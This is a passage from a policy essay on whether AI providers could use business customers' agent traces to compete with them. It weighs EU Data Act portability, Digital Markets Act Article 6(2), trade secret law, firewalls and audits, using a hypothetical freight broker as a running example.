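A provider could keep every promise about customers' content and still learn which products to build. *Going Headless?* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) explains how this could happen to companies that sell AI software for a single field, such as accounting or law. Founders and investors have been urging these companies to "go headless", which means giving up their own screens and letting a general agent, such as Claude or ChatGPT, call their software in the background. A lawyer would ask the agent to check a contract, and the agent would pass the job to the legal software and show her the result.

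An AI agent's owner could build its own version of a specialist's tool, or have the agent try a competitor's tool first. Even if its contracts forbid training on customers' data, the owner can learn from seeing which tools the agent calls, where jobs fail, which results users accept or revise, and which functions they request repeatedly. Open standards such as MCP don't prevent this, because the owner still chooses which tool the agent uses.

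Suppose brokers' agents call the quote-comparison tool 50,000 times a month, and users change the result 30 per cent of the time. The tool's maker can count the calls but may never find out what users did with the results. The provider can see both. It could write its own version, send it 2,500 of the calls and, without anyone reading the quotes, count how often users changed the results. That would measure the rate to within about 2 percentage points either way. If its version did as well, the provider could send it the rest of the calls.

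Microsoft has published figures of this kind for its own legal agent. In a six-month trial, more than 1,800 users generated nearly 100,000 edits and kept about seven in ten. The users had joined an early-access programme, and lawyers may keep edits they should have rejected. Harvey and its competitor Legora now offer their services inside Microsoft's Copilot. If Hydari and Muzaffar are right, Microsoft can see which jobs lawyers give to its own skills and which they still send to Harvey.

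Hydari and Muzaffar argue from economic theory and don't measure how often providers do any of this. Muzaffar also has a stake in the subject, since he works at an AI company, Ensi.ai. Their claim would be hard to test because outsiders can't easily distinguish a provider that monitors how its service is running from one that learns from it, as they acknowledge. They advise specialist companies to work with several agents and to keep direct relationships with customers, and Harvey seems to be doing both.

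### Cheaper software

Competition from a provider can benefit the people who use the software. Many companies already pay for Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini, and Allen thinks their legal teams could save money by building on those subscriptions. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pushes Deeper Into Legal Work With Claude Updates*, Tommie Tavares-Ferreira of Lawtrades, a legal-staffing company, calls the May release a "clear win" for in-house teams short of cash. LawSites' *Anthropic Goes All In on Legal* (2026) reports that legal aid groups and public defenders can get discounts, and that Claude connects to Courtroom5, a service for people who go to court without a lawyer.

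Standard economics also gives a reason to expect lower prices when a provider sells directly to users. Suppose running the model behind a contract-review tool costs £20 a month per lawyer. If the tool were free, 100 lawyers would take it, and each £1 added to the monthly price loses one of them. A provider with the only good model makes the most profit by charging a software company £60 per lawyer. The software company then makes the most profit by charging £80, and 20 lawyers buy. Each company adds its own margin and ignores the sales the other loses as a result, a problem economists call double marginalisation. A provider that sells directly to lawyers adds only one margin, so its most profitable price is £60, and 40 lawyers buy.

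But the gain depends on the provider's market power. If several equally good models compete, the software company already pays close to £20 for one and charges £60, so bypassing the software company saves lawyers nothing. The provider's entry could still lower the price by giving the software company a competitor, as long as the provider keeps supplying that company with a good model on the old terms. If it doesn't, customers can end up with less choice, as the Windsurf users who lost Claude did.

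It is also too early to say how much anyone has saved. Ferrari doubts that the savings are clear, because setting up the plugin takes work and specialist products connect to more of the software lawyers use. Bloomberg Law, which reported both her view and Allen's, sells legal AI tools that compete with Anthropic's.

### Entering the customer's own trade

All these launches were in software or in help with using it, and none turned a provider into a law firm, a bank or an insurer. According to DIGIT, Anthropic stressed that its legal plugin does not give legal advice and that licensed attorneys should review its output before anyone relies on it. Most US states also bar companies that aren't owned by lawyers from practising law.

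Hydari and Muzaffar give a more general reason to expect providers to stop at this line. They draw on the economist David Teece, who argued that the profits from an invention often go to whoever controls the other things needed to sell it. The British company EMI developed the CT scanner, but General Electric and Siemens took over the business because they had the factories, hospital sales teams and service networks. In professional work, the equivalent assets include procedures that regulators accept, records that would stand up in court, and a licensed person to sign the result, such as the auditor who must sign an audit even if an agent drafted it.

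How much this protects a firm depends on its trade. An American freight broker has to register with the federal government and post a $75,000 bond, which would be no obstacle to OpenAI. It would have more trouble finding hauliers who trust it and dealing with customers whose loads spoil. An insurer needs a regulator's permission and enough capital to survive losses expected only once in 200 years. It can also owe money on a back injury for decades. Tying up billions in reserves to compete with insurers looks like a poor use of money for a company that can earn a good return by selling software to all of them.

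A provider could legally avoid some of these barriers. Insurers often let a separate firm, called a managing general agent, choose customers and set prices while the insurer supplies the capital and bears most of the risk. A provider that knew how to price claims better than anyone could take that role, although it would still need a licence. Responsibility can also shift over time. Hydari and Muzaffar cite robo-advisers, programs that manage people's investments with little human involvement. Regulators accepted them, but the companies that run them must still register as investment advisers and act in their clients' interests.

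The provider could also take a customer's business without entering its trade, by selling to that customer's customers. Anthropic aimed its first legal plugin at companies' in-house legal teams. A team that can check its own contracts has less reason to pay a law firm to do it, even if the law firm uses Claude too. In freight, the provider could sell shippers an agent that finds lorries directly, which would save them the broker's margin.

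Such an agent might handle a routine load well enough with public information and a good model, but it would need the information in the broker's traces to handle a load of fish on a Friday.

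## What data portability law lets a firm take with it

If a broker hears that its provider is about to sell such an agent to shippers, it may want to leave and take its traces with it. In the EU, the Data Act gives it a legal right to most of them. The Act has applied since 12 September 2025 and covers firms as well as people. The fish broker is based in the UK, so it would have to move its office to the EU to benefit.

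### The Data Act's switching rules

The Act sets rules for switching between "data processing services". Its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, defines these as digital services that give customers on-demand access to a shared, adjustable pool of computing resources with little effort from the provider. The rules apply to providers anywhere in the world that serve customers in the EU.

Agent platforms probably meet the definition, though this is not settled. The European Commission's *FAQ Data Act versione 1.4 22 gennaio 2026* (2026), which isn't binding, explains that the definition can cover infrastructure, platforms and finished software, but not someone merely using a function that such a service makes possible, such as listening to music. Applying this test to AI in *The EU Data Act and Generative AI*, Gauci finds it hard to see how the rules could exclude access to a model sold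 by the token, because a business that pays for it is in substance buying computing. A consumer chatbot is more like the music service, because its user wants answers. Business versions come closer to the definition the more they let customers administer workspaces, control how long data is kept and deploy their own models.

By this reasoning, a platform where the broker builds and runs its own agents is covered, but a packaged legal assistant might not be. Latham & Watkins treats the status of AI services as an open question. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* calls the scope of the definition "genuinely contested", especially for finished software.

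Services that a provider builds mainly for one customer face fewer requirements. An agent that OpenAI's engineers designed only for the broker might qualify, and OpenAI could then still charge for the switch. But according to the European Commission, OpenAI would have to export the broker's data in a usable format. Test versions are exempt altogether.

For an ordinary service, the Act sets a timetable. Suppose the broker gives notice on 1 March:

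1. The notice period can last at most two months, so the switch must begin by 1 May.
2. The provider then has at most 30 days to carry out the switch, and has to keep the service running meanwhile. If 30 days is technically unfeasible, it must justify this within 14 working days of the request, and can take up to seven months. The broker can also extend the period once, for as long as it thinks it needs.
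3. After the switch, the broker has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data, which takes it to 30 June.
4. The provider must then erase the broker's exportable data.

Exportable data means the inputs and outputs of the service and the metadata that the customer's use generates "directly or indirectly". It excludes anything that is the intellectual property or a trade secret of the provider or a third party. The contract has to list every category of data the customer can take, and every category of internal data the provider withholds to protect its trade secrets. The provider can't use these exceptions to delay the customer's switch.

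The customer can also take its "digital assets", such as applications and settings, if its right to use them doesn't depend on its contract with the old provider. The broker can take its own scripts, but not a tool it licensed from the provider for the length of the contract.

From 12 January 2027, providers can't charge for switching. Until then, they can charge only what the switch costs them. The ban will make little difference to most users of agents, because text takes up little space. A common list price for moving data out of a cloud is about $0.09 a gigabyte, so moving 100 gigabytes of traces would cost about $9. A customer that stays and regularly copies its data to a second provider may still have to pay the cost of each transfer.

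Penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early don't count as switching charges, so providers can still charge them. They could cost the broker much more than $9 if it signed for three years and wants to leave after one. Greenberg Traurig points out that it isn't clear whether the Act lets a customer end a fixed-term contract early or only move its data.

The old provider also doesn't have to make the broker's agent work elsewhere. Companies that rent out basic infrastructure, such as servers and storage, must help a departing customer achieve "functional equivalence", a minimum level of the same functions at the new provider. Providers of platforms and finished software have lesser duties, mainly to offer open interfaces and export the data in a structured, machine-readable format. The European Commission confirms that neither kind of provider has to rebuild the customer's service at the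 new provider.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Data Act as part of the Digital Omnibus. The changes to switching are not in force. The EU's member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament come next, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Parliament's position is not expected before early 2027, according to an industry letter cited in Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation (2025/0359)* reports that a separate omnibus on AI rules did enter into force on 27 July 2026, which may explain some of the confusion about whether the switching changes are in force.

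The proposal would exempt contracts signed by 12 September 2025 from most of the switching rules if the provider is small or medium-sized, or if it has largely adapted the service to a particular customer. In the member states' summer 2026 draft, neither exemption covered basic infrastructure, and the ban on switching charges still applied to exempt contracts. The draft also expressly allowed proportionate penalties for leaving early.

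Two of Parliament's committees want to delete the exemptions. Simmons & Simmons reports that they worry providers would relabel standard products as custom-made to avoid the rules. Keeping or deleting the exemptions would change little for a broker that signs a standard contract with OpenAI or Anthropic today, because the contract is too recent and the provider too large for the exemptions to apply. A bank whose provider adapted agents for it in early 2025 has more to lose if the exemptions stay.

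### What the broker could take

The table applies the Act to the broker's records, assuming that the platform is covered. The answers follow from the Act's wording, which a court could read differently.

| Item | Can the broker export it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Skill files | Exportable | The broker wrote them and put them into the service |
| Connections and permissions | Exportable, as a record | Settings and access rights count as digital assets, but an administrator has to set them up again |
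| Traces | Exportable, with one doubt | They consist of inputs and outputs, though the provider may withhold the model's hidden reasoning |
| Corrections | Exportable | The dispatcher typed them to the agent, or made them in the broker's own software |
| Evaluation sets | Exportable | The broker supplied the cases and the approved answers |
| Agent memory | Exportable | The agent wrote the notes while working for the broker |
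| Labels and usage statistics about the broker | Doubtful | They may be metadata from the broker's use, but the provider can claim them as its own |
| Adapted weights of an open-weight model | Doubtful | Anyone can get the original model, but the Act doesn't mention weights |
| Adapted weights of a closed model | Not exportable | They would reveal part of the provider's model, or be useless without it |
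| Lessons drawn across customers | Not exportable | They combine many firms' records, and the provider can claim them as a trade secret |

The Act's definition of exportable data for switching expressly includes output data. Gauci would disagree with part of this table, because he writes that the Act provides no way to obtain model weights or "model outputs as such". He is probably right about the weights of a provider's own model. But the passage he cites on outputs, which excludes information derived by complex proprietary algorithms, comes from the rules on connected devices rather than switching. If outputs weren't exportable, the broker could take the emails it sent to its agent but not the bookings the agent made.

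The trace of the fish load also contains the hauliers' quotes. The hauliers sent those quotes to the broker themselves, so a provider would have a weak case for withholding them as third parties' trade secrets, which the Act also excludes. Some providers show customers only a summary of the model's reasoning, partly to stop competitors from training on it, and they could more plausibly call the full version a trade secret. The broker could then see what its old agent did without always knowing why.

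The Act requires a structured format but doesn't explicitly require each correction to stay attached to the booking it corrected. Without the bookings, a file of 4,000 corrections would be nearly useless to the new agent. A firm also can't export data the provider didn't keep, so a broker with zero data retention has to save its own traces.

The Act could let customers take more data than a product's ordinary exports include. If Claude Tag counts as a data processing service, an EU customer that leaves should be able to demand the memory and transcripts, which Anthropic's ordinary data exports leave out. Anthropic could meet that demand another way, so the omission doesn't show that it is breaking the law.

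OpenAI regards a label such as "freight, rebooking, human override" as its own metadata. The Data Act defines metadata as a structured description of data's contents or use that helps someone find or use the data, and such a label arguably fits that definition. If it does, the broker could ask for every label OpenAI has attached to the broker's work, and would learn what OpenAI's classifiers detect. OpenAI could reply that its system of categories is a trade secret.

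The broker's claim to adapted weights depends partly on whether the model is open or closed. When a provider fine-tunes a closed model for the broker, the result is either a complete altered copy of the model, which the provider couldn't hand over without giving away its main asset, or a small set of adjustments that is useless without the original. OpenAI promises that a custom model is for the customer's use alone, but that promise doesn't give the broker a copy. With an open-weight model, the broker could download the same original and add the adjustments itself, so it has a better argument that they are its own digital asset. In either case, it can take the examples it used for training and train another model on them.

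That last step may conflict with the terms that forbid customers to use a provider's outputs to develop competing models. The Act bars contractual obstacles to porting data, but it doesn't clearly settle what the customer may do with the data afterwards. A provider could argue that training a model isn't porting.

Even if the Act is read generously, it removes only part of the cost of moving. In Farrell and Klemperer's simple model, the £15,000 cost of changing sellers raised the broker's second-year price to almost £55,000. Suppose the Act saves the broker £6,000 by sparing it fees and the work of reconstructing records. Setting up permissions, testing the new agent and retraining staff would still cost £9,000, so the provider could charge almost £49,000. The introductory price would also rise, from £25,000 to £31,000, because the provider would earn less from the broker later.

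### GDPR Article 20 and the Digital Markets Act

The EU's better-known portability right is Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It lets a person obtain the personal data they have provided to an organisation, in a machine-readable format, and pass it to another. The right applies only if the organisation processes the data by automated means, on the basis of the person's consent or a contract with them. In 2017 guidance, EU regulators interpreted "provided" to include what a service observes about someone, such as their search history or heart rate, but not what it infers from those observations.

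The broker can't use this right because the GDPR protects only human beings, and the rate for a chilled lorry to Aberdeen isn't personal data. The dispatcher can, but probably not for her corrections. As her employer, the broker usually decides why and how to process them, and the AI provider acts on its instructions, so she would have to ask the broker. The right covers only data processed on the basis of consent or a contract, and the broker could reply that it relies on neither because it keeps the traces to run its business. Article 20 therefore does little for the professionals Crimmins worries about, whose judgment stays behind in an agent when they leave. It is more useful for the chats in the dispatcher's personal ChatGPT account, including any hauliers' emails she pasted there.

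The Digital Markets Act does give rights to firms, but only against "gatekeepers", very large companies that the Commission has designated for particular services. A gatekeeper has to let its users take the data they provide or generate, free of charge and in real time, or authorise a third party to take it. Another provision gives businesses that reach customers through a gatekeeper similar access to the data from those dealings, so an Amazon merchant can get records of its own sales. If the records identify shoppers, the shoppers have to agree.

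Real-time access would suit the broker better than a single export when it leaves. But although the law can cover cloud computing and virtual assistants, in late 2025 the Commission had designated no company for either, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was a gatekeeper for any service. In November 2025, the Commission began investigating whether to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, and opened a wider inquiry into how well the law suits cloud services. Simmons & Simmons reports that the wider inquiry should publish its final report by May 2027. Designating Azure might help firms whose agents run on Foundry, but it wouldn't apply to a broker that buys directly from Anthropic.

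### Britain and the United States

If the fish broker stays in Britain, it can't rely on the EU's Data Act. Britain has kept its own version of Article 20, but that also protects individuals, not firms. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is more promising because it lets ministers require companies in a given sector to share data with their customers, including businesses, or with third parties those customers choose. But ministers have to make regulations for each sector, and until they do so for agent platforms, the Act doesn't help the broker.

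Britain's competition regulator finished an investigation of the cloud market in July 2025. It found that fewer than 1 per cent of customers changed provider each year, and recommended considering special rules for Amazon and Microsoft. By then, Amazon, Microsoft and Google had all dropped their fees for customers moving their data out for good, so the fees evidently weren't the only thing stopping customers from switching.

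The United States has no general federal right for a firm to take its data out of a service. California law entitles individuals, but not companies, to a portable copy of their personal information. An American broker therefore has to rely on its contract, and should copy its traces before it gives notice. OpenAI's 30-day deadline for deleting a departing customer's content protects confidentiality, but a customer that forgets to make a copy loses the content.

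### What portability has done elsewhere

The right to keep a phone number when changing networks is the clearest success. In *Do Switching Costs Make Markets More or Less Competitive?*, Viard (2007) found that AT&T and MCI cut the prices in their contracts with business customers after American businesses gained the right to move their toll-free numbers in 1993. In *The Economic Impact of Wireless Number Portability*, Park (2011) found a similar effect when American mobile customers gained the same right in November 2003. Average prices fell by about 1 per cent for plans with the fewest minutes, 5 per cent for medium plans and 7 per cent for the largest, whose users had presumably given their number to the most people.

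In *The Impact of Mobile Number Portability on Price, Competition and Consumer Welfare*, Cho, Ferreira and Telang compared 15 EU countries that introduced number portability at different times between 1999 and 2006, and estimated that it lowered prices by about 8 per cent. Lyons (2006), in *Measuring the Benefits of Mobile Number Portability*, found that it lowered prices and increased switching only where transfers took five days or less. The Data Act allows up to three months for an ordinary switch, so the broker has no right to insist on a faster one, even though it may be able to copy its files in an afternoon.

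A phone number is also unusually easy to move. It works on any network as soon as it is transferred, and the old operator learns nothing from having had it. Bank records are a closer comparison. Under open banking, a customer can tell a bank to share their transaction history with another company, which might use it to offer a loan or advice. *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry* (Babina, Bahaj and colleagues, 2025) found that 49 countries had adopted such policies, and that venture-capital investment in financial technology companies rose by about half after adoption.

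Governments don't adopt open banking at random, so some of that growth might have happened anyway. Babina and colleagues also used detailed British data to study a scheme that made large banks share credit information about businesses with a turnover below £25 million. They compared these businesses with slightly larger ones outside the scheme and found that those inside it formed more new borrowing relationships with non-bank lenders. This is good evidence that moving a firm's records can help new competitors enter.

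In their model, sharing data for advice benefits everyone, but sharing it for credit makes some borrowers worse off. Once reliable borrowers can prove they are reliable, lenders charge more to borrowers who are expensive to serve or who keep their records private. Likewise, a new agent provider might offer a discount to brokers that show it their traces, and suspect that the rest have difficult work.

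Under open banking, unlike under the Data Act, the customer usually stays with the bank, which keeps sharing the customer's records. Some of the Act's rules also cover customers that use two services in parallel, so the broker might send its traces to a second provider each night without leaving the first. But in Britain, a regulator made the nine largest banks adopt a common format for open banking transfers, while the Data Act leaves comparable standards for agents to later decisions.

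Without that kind of infrastructure, portability has disappointed. Wong and Henderson (2019), in *The Right to Data Portability in Practice*, sent 230 requests under Article 20. They received files in many different formats, and some organisations confused this right with others in the GDPR. Syrmoudis, Mager and colleagues (2021), in *Data Portability between Online Services*, checked what data 182 online services, including the 100 most visited websites in Germany, would export and whether they would import data from elsewhere. The biggest services exported more data than smaller ones, although economists had expected incumbents to give away as little as possible. Syrmoudis and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any direct way to move data between services. Few people can use the exported files, so an incumbent risks little by providing them.

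Agents may make better use of transferred data than social networks did. A new agent can work out most of a badly organised folder of notes and bookings, whereas a photo-sharing site in 2020 couldn't use a file in the wrong format. The broker still has to check the agent's interpretation.

### Lam and Liu's objection

Portability can also help the incumbent. Lam and Liu (2020), in *Does Data Portability Facilitate Entry?*, consider customers who decide how much data to give a service before a competitor arrives. If they know they can take the data away later, they give the incumbent more. The incumbent analyses this data to improve its service, and customers can't take the improvement with them. Portability makes switching easier for a given amount of data, but the improvement from the extra data gives customers more reason to stay. If the second effect is larger, portability deters entry.

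A simplified example shows when this happens. Suppose brokers without a right to export are cautious and put only 40 per cent of their work on the platform. A broker that leaves loses records worth £100 a year to it for each percentage point of its work that was on the platform. The platform also improves by learning from all the brokers' work, and this is worth £150 a year to every customer for each percentage point that a typical broker contributes. Leaving therefore costs a broker 40 × (£100 + £150), or £10,000 a year, and a new provider would have to be better or cheaper by at least that much to attract it.

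Now the law lets brokers export all their records. This reassures them, so they put 80 per cent of their work on the platform. A broker that leaves keeps its records but loses an improvement worth 80 × £150, or £12,000. Portability has therefore made the new provider's job harder.

If the improvement were worth only £50 per point, the same change would have reduced the new provider's task from £6,000 to £4,000. In general, call the value of the records r and the value of the improvement b, both per percentage point, and let portability raise the share of work on the platform from x to y. Portability deters entry if

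b(y − x) > rx

The left side is the extra improvement brokers lose by leaving, and the right side is the value of the records they can now keep. With these shares, portability deters entry if b is above £100.

No single broker has a reason to prevent this, because its own work contributes little to the improvement. It gets a better agent by handing over more, and it knows it can take the files back.

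The argument depends on the provider learning from its customers' work. A provider that kept its promise about training and learned only a little from usage statistics would have a low b, and portability would then mostly help its competitors. The example also assumes that the new provider has learned nothing from freight. If 20 brokers brought it their old traces and let it learn from them, it would start with years of experience and the gap would be smaller. Lam and Liu show that the harm is possible, but not how often it happens. The phone studies can't show this either, because a network had nothing to learn from a phone number.

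### What the provider keeps

The Data Act's erasure rule deals with part of this problem. Once the broker has left and had time to retrieve its files, the provider must erase all exportable data that the broker generated or that relates directly to it. Taylor Wessing notes that this makes it harder for providers to keep using the data for analytics and product improvement. A later change of policy also can't affect traces that have been erased or that a customer keeps in its own storage.

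But the duty to erase covers exportable data and the customer's digital assets, so it stops roughly where the right to export does. If the provider can withhold something as its own trade secret, it can probably also keep it. Suppose the provider ran a system like Clio on its customers' traces in 2026 and found that 60 brokers distrust the cheapest quote on a Friday. When the fish broker leaves in 2027, it takes its skills, its traces and its notes on the unreliable haulier, and the provider deletes its copies. The provider still has the finding about Friday quotes, and the agent it sells to shippers can use it.

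## Rules against using customers' data to compete with them

A law that kept the provider from using its finding about Friday quotes in an agent for shippers would have to restrict how the provider uses what it has learned, no matter who holds the files. The EU has applied a rule like this to the largest online platforms since March 2024. In December 2026 it extended the rule to two cloud services on which firms run AI agents.

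### Article 6(2) of the Digital Markets Act

Article 6(2) of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) bars a gatekeeper from using its business users' non-public data to compete with them. The ban covers any such data that those businesses or their customers provide or generate while using the gatekeeper's service, expressly including aggregated data and anything the gatekeeper can infer from a business's activities. It therefore closes the gap that Amazon's own policy left in the case of Fortem's boot organiser. If the ban applied to the freight platform, it would cover a finding that 60 brokers distrust cheap Friday quotes, even though the finding names none of them.

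The ban applies only when the gatekeeper uses the data to compete. Selling shippers an agent that does the broker's job would presumably count as competing. If the provider instead raised the broker's fee because it saw from the broker's records that the broker couldn't afford to leave, the ban probably wouldn't apply, since the provider would be acting as the broker's supplier and not its competitor.

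A gatekeeper has to "ensure and demonstrate" that it complies, so a business doesn't have to prove a breach by itself. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026) says gatekeepers usually do this with access controls, staff training and internal audits, and acknowledges that users may not be able to see the effects. It also reports evidence that gatekeepers have held back from problematic conduct because the Commission was watching, but gives no examples. None of the seven non-compliance cases the Commission had opened by April 2026 concerned Article 6(2), which may mean that gatekeepers are obeying it or that breaches are hard to find.

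### Which AI services the ban covers

In April 2026 the ban covered 23 services, none of which was a cloud service or a standalone AI service. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), published that month, concluded that the Act didn't need revising, although many respondents had asked for it to cover AI services.

Neither Amazon Web Services (AWS) nor Microsoft's Azure met the Digital Markets Act's thresholds for designation, which depend partly on numbers of individual users, and those are hard to count when customers are companies. But the European Commission can also designate a service after an investigation. In June, its *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) found signs that customers were locked in, and described the two companies' AI tools and partnerships as a decisive factor in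 how firms choose a cloud. The Commission designated both clouds on 8 December. Amazon and Microsoft have six months to comply and risk fines of up to 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover if they don't (Kirkwood, 2026, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud*). Amazon plans to challenge the decision in court, and Microsoft complained that the Commission had left out Google Cloud (Faisal, 2026, *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers*).

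The Commission's staff had already written that Article 6(2) would apply fully to any designated cloud. The article also covers services that a gatekeeper provides together with the designated cloud, which should include Foundry, Microsoft's agent platform. So from June 2027, a company that sells legal software on Azure could object if Microsoft used the company's data to improve Copilot for Legal.

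OpenAI and Anthropic are still outside the ban. A gatekeeper's designation also covers companies it controls, but Microsoft's stake of about 27 per cent probably doesn't give it control of OpenAI. In August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under a different law, the Digital Services Act. That law requires risk assessments and independent audits, among other duties (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*), but it doesn't stop OpenAI from using a business customer's data to compete with that customer.

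The most likely way for the Digital Markets Act to cover OpenAI is through its existing category of virtual assistants. The Act defines a virtual assistant as software that processes requests and uses them to give access to other services, which fairly describes an agent. The Commission has said it will assess whether some AI services qualify. ChatGPT's search function alone has 159.1 million users in the EU, above the Act's threshold of 45 million a month. If the Commission designated ChatGPT as a virtual assistant, a broker whose app shows quotes inside ChatGPT would have a good claim to protection under the Act.

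A broker that only runs its agents on Azure has a weaker claim. Article 6(2) protects "business users", meaning those who use the gatekeeper's service in the course of supplying goods or services to end users, who must also use that service. A company whose quote-comparison tool runs on Azure easily qualifies, because its customers log in to the tool. The broker's shippers send emails and get lorries, and may never use Azure in any meaningful sense. The broker might then be an end user itself, entitled to a continuous copy of its data but not to object if Microsoft uses that data to compete with it. The Act's annex on counting users supports this reading, because it counts only firms that provide cloud services on a cloud as that cloud's business users.

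The Commission's wider inquiry into clouds is still open and may resolve these uncertainties. Perkins Coie's *The European Commission's First Review of the Digital Markets Act* reports that the inquiry could lead to targeted changes without a new law. The fish broker would have to be established in the EU to benefit from any changes. Britain's competition regulator can stop companies from "using data unfairly", but only after designating them as having strategic market status.

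### Amazon's commitments

Amazon has been under a narrower version of the ban for longer. To settle the case about merchants' data, it promised the Commission in December 2022 that its retail business would not use non-public data about independent sellers. The promise covers individual and aggregated data, whether employees or automated systems use it, and applies to Amazon's sales of other companies' brands as well as its own. An independent trustee monitors compliance and reports to the Commission, and sellers can complain through a dedicated channel. If Amazon breaks the promise, the Commission can fine it without proving that it broke competition law. Britain's regulator accepted a similar promise in 2023.

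Amazon's promise to the EU on data lasts five years. Its expiry should matter little, because Amazon's marketplace is also a designated service under the Digital Markets Act, and Article 6(2) of that Act has no end date.

Little is known about whether Amazon has kept its promise. The Commission hasn't announced a breach, but the trustee's reports aren't public. Outsiders could look for indirect evidence by comparing the products Amazon started selling before and after the promise took effect. If Amazon once relied on private data to choose products and has stopped, its choices should now be easier to predict from public sales ranks and reviews. The comparison would be rough, because Amazon's strategy has also changed for other reasons, but it wouldn't require anyone's permission.

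### Article 4(13) of the Data Act

The rule closest to what the broker needs is in the Data Act, but it was written for data from machines. Suppose a haulier's refrigerated trailer reports its temperature and location to its manufacturer. Under Article 4(13), the manufacturer may use the non-personal data only under a contract with the haulier. Even then, it may not use the data to derive insights about the haulier's "economic situation, assets and production methods", or about how the haulier uses the trailer, if this could undermine the haulier's position in its markets.

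This goes further than Article 6(2), because the manufacturer doesn't have to be a competitor or a very large company. The Act's recitals give the example of a company that learns from a farm's machinery how the farm is doing, then uses this against the farmer when negotiating to buy the crop. They also mention adding such data to market-wide databases, such as those used to forecast crop yields. A similar rule for agents might stop a provider from using the broker's margins against the broker in a negotiation, and perhaps from combining 101 brokers' traces to analyze the whole freight market.

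However, Article 4(13) covers only data from connected products, which are physical items, and from the software they need to work, and an agent platform is neither. It therefore bars the trailer's manufacturer from using the fish's temperature against the haulier, but it doesn't restrict what the agent platform does with the dispatcher's reason for choosing that trailer.

Article 13 of the Data Act is less noticed but may help the broker more. It covers unfair terms in contracts about data between businesses, and it isn't limited to connected products. A term is presumed unfair if one business imposed it and it lets that business use the other's data in a way that seriously harms the other's legitimate interests, particularly if the data is commercially sensitive. A term counts as imposed only if the other business tried to negotiate it and couldn't. A broker in the EU should therefore ask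 OpenAI to remove the clause on classifying business data, and keep a record of any refusal. Article 13 can strike out a term that permits harmful use, but it doesn't help anyone find out whether harmful use has happened.

### What the broker would have to prove

Where these statutes don't apply, the broker would have to rely on trade secret law or its contract. In Britain and the EU, information is a trade secret if people in the trade don't generally know it and can't easily get it, if it is valuable because it is secret, and if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner also has to show that the other side obtained, used or disclosed it unlawfully, for example in breach of a duty of confidence.

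The broker's annotated list of hauliers might qualify as a trade secret, because each haulier knows his own record but only the broker has the whole list. The Friday rule is harder to protect. If 60 brokers learned it independently, a court could reasonably conclude that the trade already knows it. Trade secret law is therefore weakest for the knowledge a provider gains by pooling customers' data, because pooling keeps only the lessons that many customers have learned.

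Even for the list, the broker would have to show that the provider used the broker's information. A provider may lawfully learn the same things on its own, for instance from retired dispatchers. The terms the broker accepted also matter, because a use they permit isn't unlawful.

In a contract claim, the broker would have to prove only that OpenAI used the broker's content to develop or improve OpenAI's services, because OpenAI's promise not to do so applies whether or not the content is secret. But the promise doesn't cover the schemas and statistics that OpenAI treats as its own system data.

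Detection is the hardest part of either claim. Besides planting an invented haulier in its traces, the broker could test the agent that the provider sells to shippers. Suppose the broker has ten unusual habits, such as avoiding a certain depot at the end of the month, and an agent that had never seen its records would have a one in four chance of showing each habit. If the habits are unrelated, the chance that such an agent would show at least eight of them is about 1 in 2,400. But if the habits are common in the trade, and any competent agent would have a four in five chance of showing each one, the chance rises to about two in three. The test can therefore detect copying from a distinctive broker but not learning from averages, and the provider could still argue that its model developed the habits without using the broker's records.

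A strong test result might persuade a court or arbitrator to order OpenAI to disclose its training records. If the records proved the breach, the broker would probably care more about stopping the provider from using what it had learned than about receiving capped damages. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete the face-recognition models it had built from users' photos. A court would hesitate to order the same for a general model that was very expensive to train and for which the broker's traces were a tiny part of the training data. It might instead order the provider to withdraw the freight agent or pay damages.

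### Firewalls, audits and customer-held records

Dinneen and Vagle expect labs to change or get around their promises about data as their market power grows. If they are right, a remedy has to keep working even after a lab has a strong reason to escape it.

An internal firewall separates the staff who can see customers' data from those who build competing products. When PepsiCo bought two of its bottlers in 2010, it gained access to the plans of Dr Pepper, whose drinks they also bottled. The Federal Trade Commission let the purchase go ahead on condition that only staff who needed this information for bottling could see it. An AI provider could similarly stop its freight team from seeing brokers' traces. It would have to duplicate some work, and its engineers would be slower to fix problems they weren't allowed to look at.

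But a firewall between people doesn't stop knowledge from passing through a model. If one team trains the provider's general model on the traces, the freight team's agent improves even if the two teams never communicate. A firewall for agents would also have to control which data each training run uses. The executives who decide whether to enter freight would still oversee both teams, and a provider that set up its own firewall could remove it.

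Outside audits make it harder for a provider to secretly use customers' data to compete with them. An auditor could trace each training set to its sources, check who had opened customers' records and report to a regulator, as Amazon's trustee does. The provider would have to keep detailed logs and let outsiders see some of its most valuable secrets. An auditor might also miss data that never appeared in the logs, or be lenient with a client that could replace it.

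Sampling also has limits, because it finds repeated breaches more reliably than isolated ones. The Commission's staff describe a gatekeeper whose lawyers inspect a random sample of requests for data every week. Suppose employees make 1,000 requests a week, five of them improper, and the lawyers inspect 50. The lawyers have about a 23 per cent chance of picking at least one improper request in any one week, and a 92 per cent chance over ten weeks. If the only improper request is one employee's request for one merchant's report, the chance of picking it is 5 per cent. Sampling also depends on the lawyers recognising an improper request when they see one.

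Keeping records with the customer, as in Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, protects customers better if Dinneen and Vagle's forecast is right, because a provider can't later read records it never kept. But a small broker may not be able to afford the storage and staff, and the provider still sees each new request.

### Separating hosting from competing businesses

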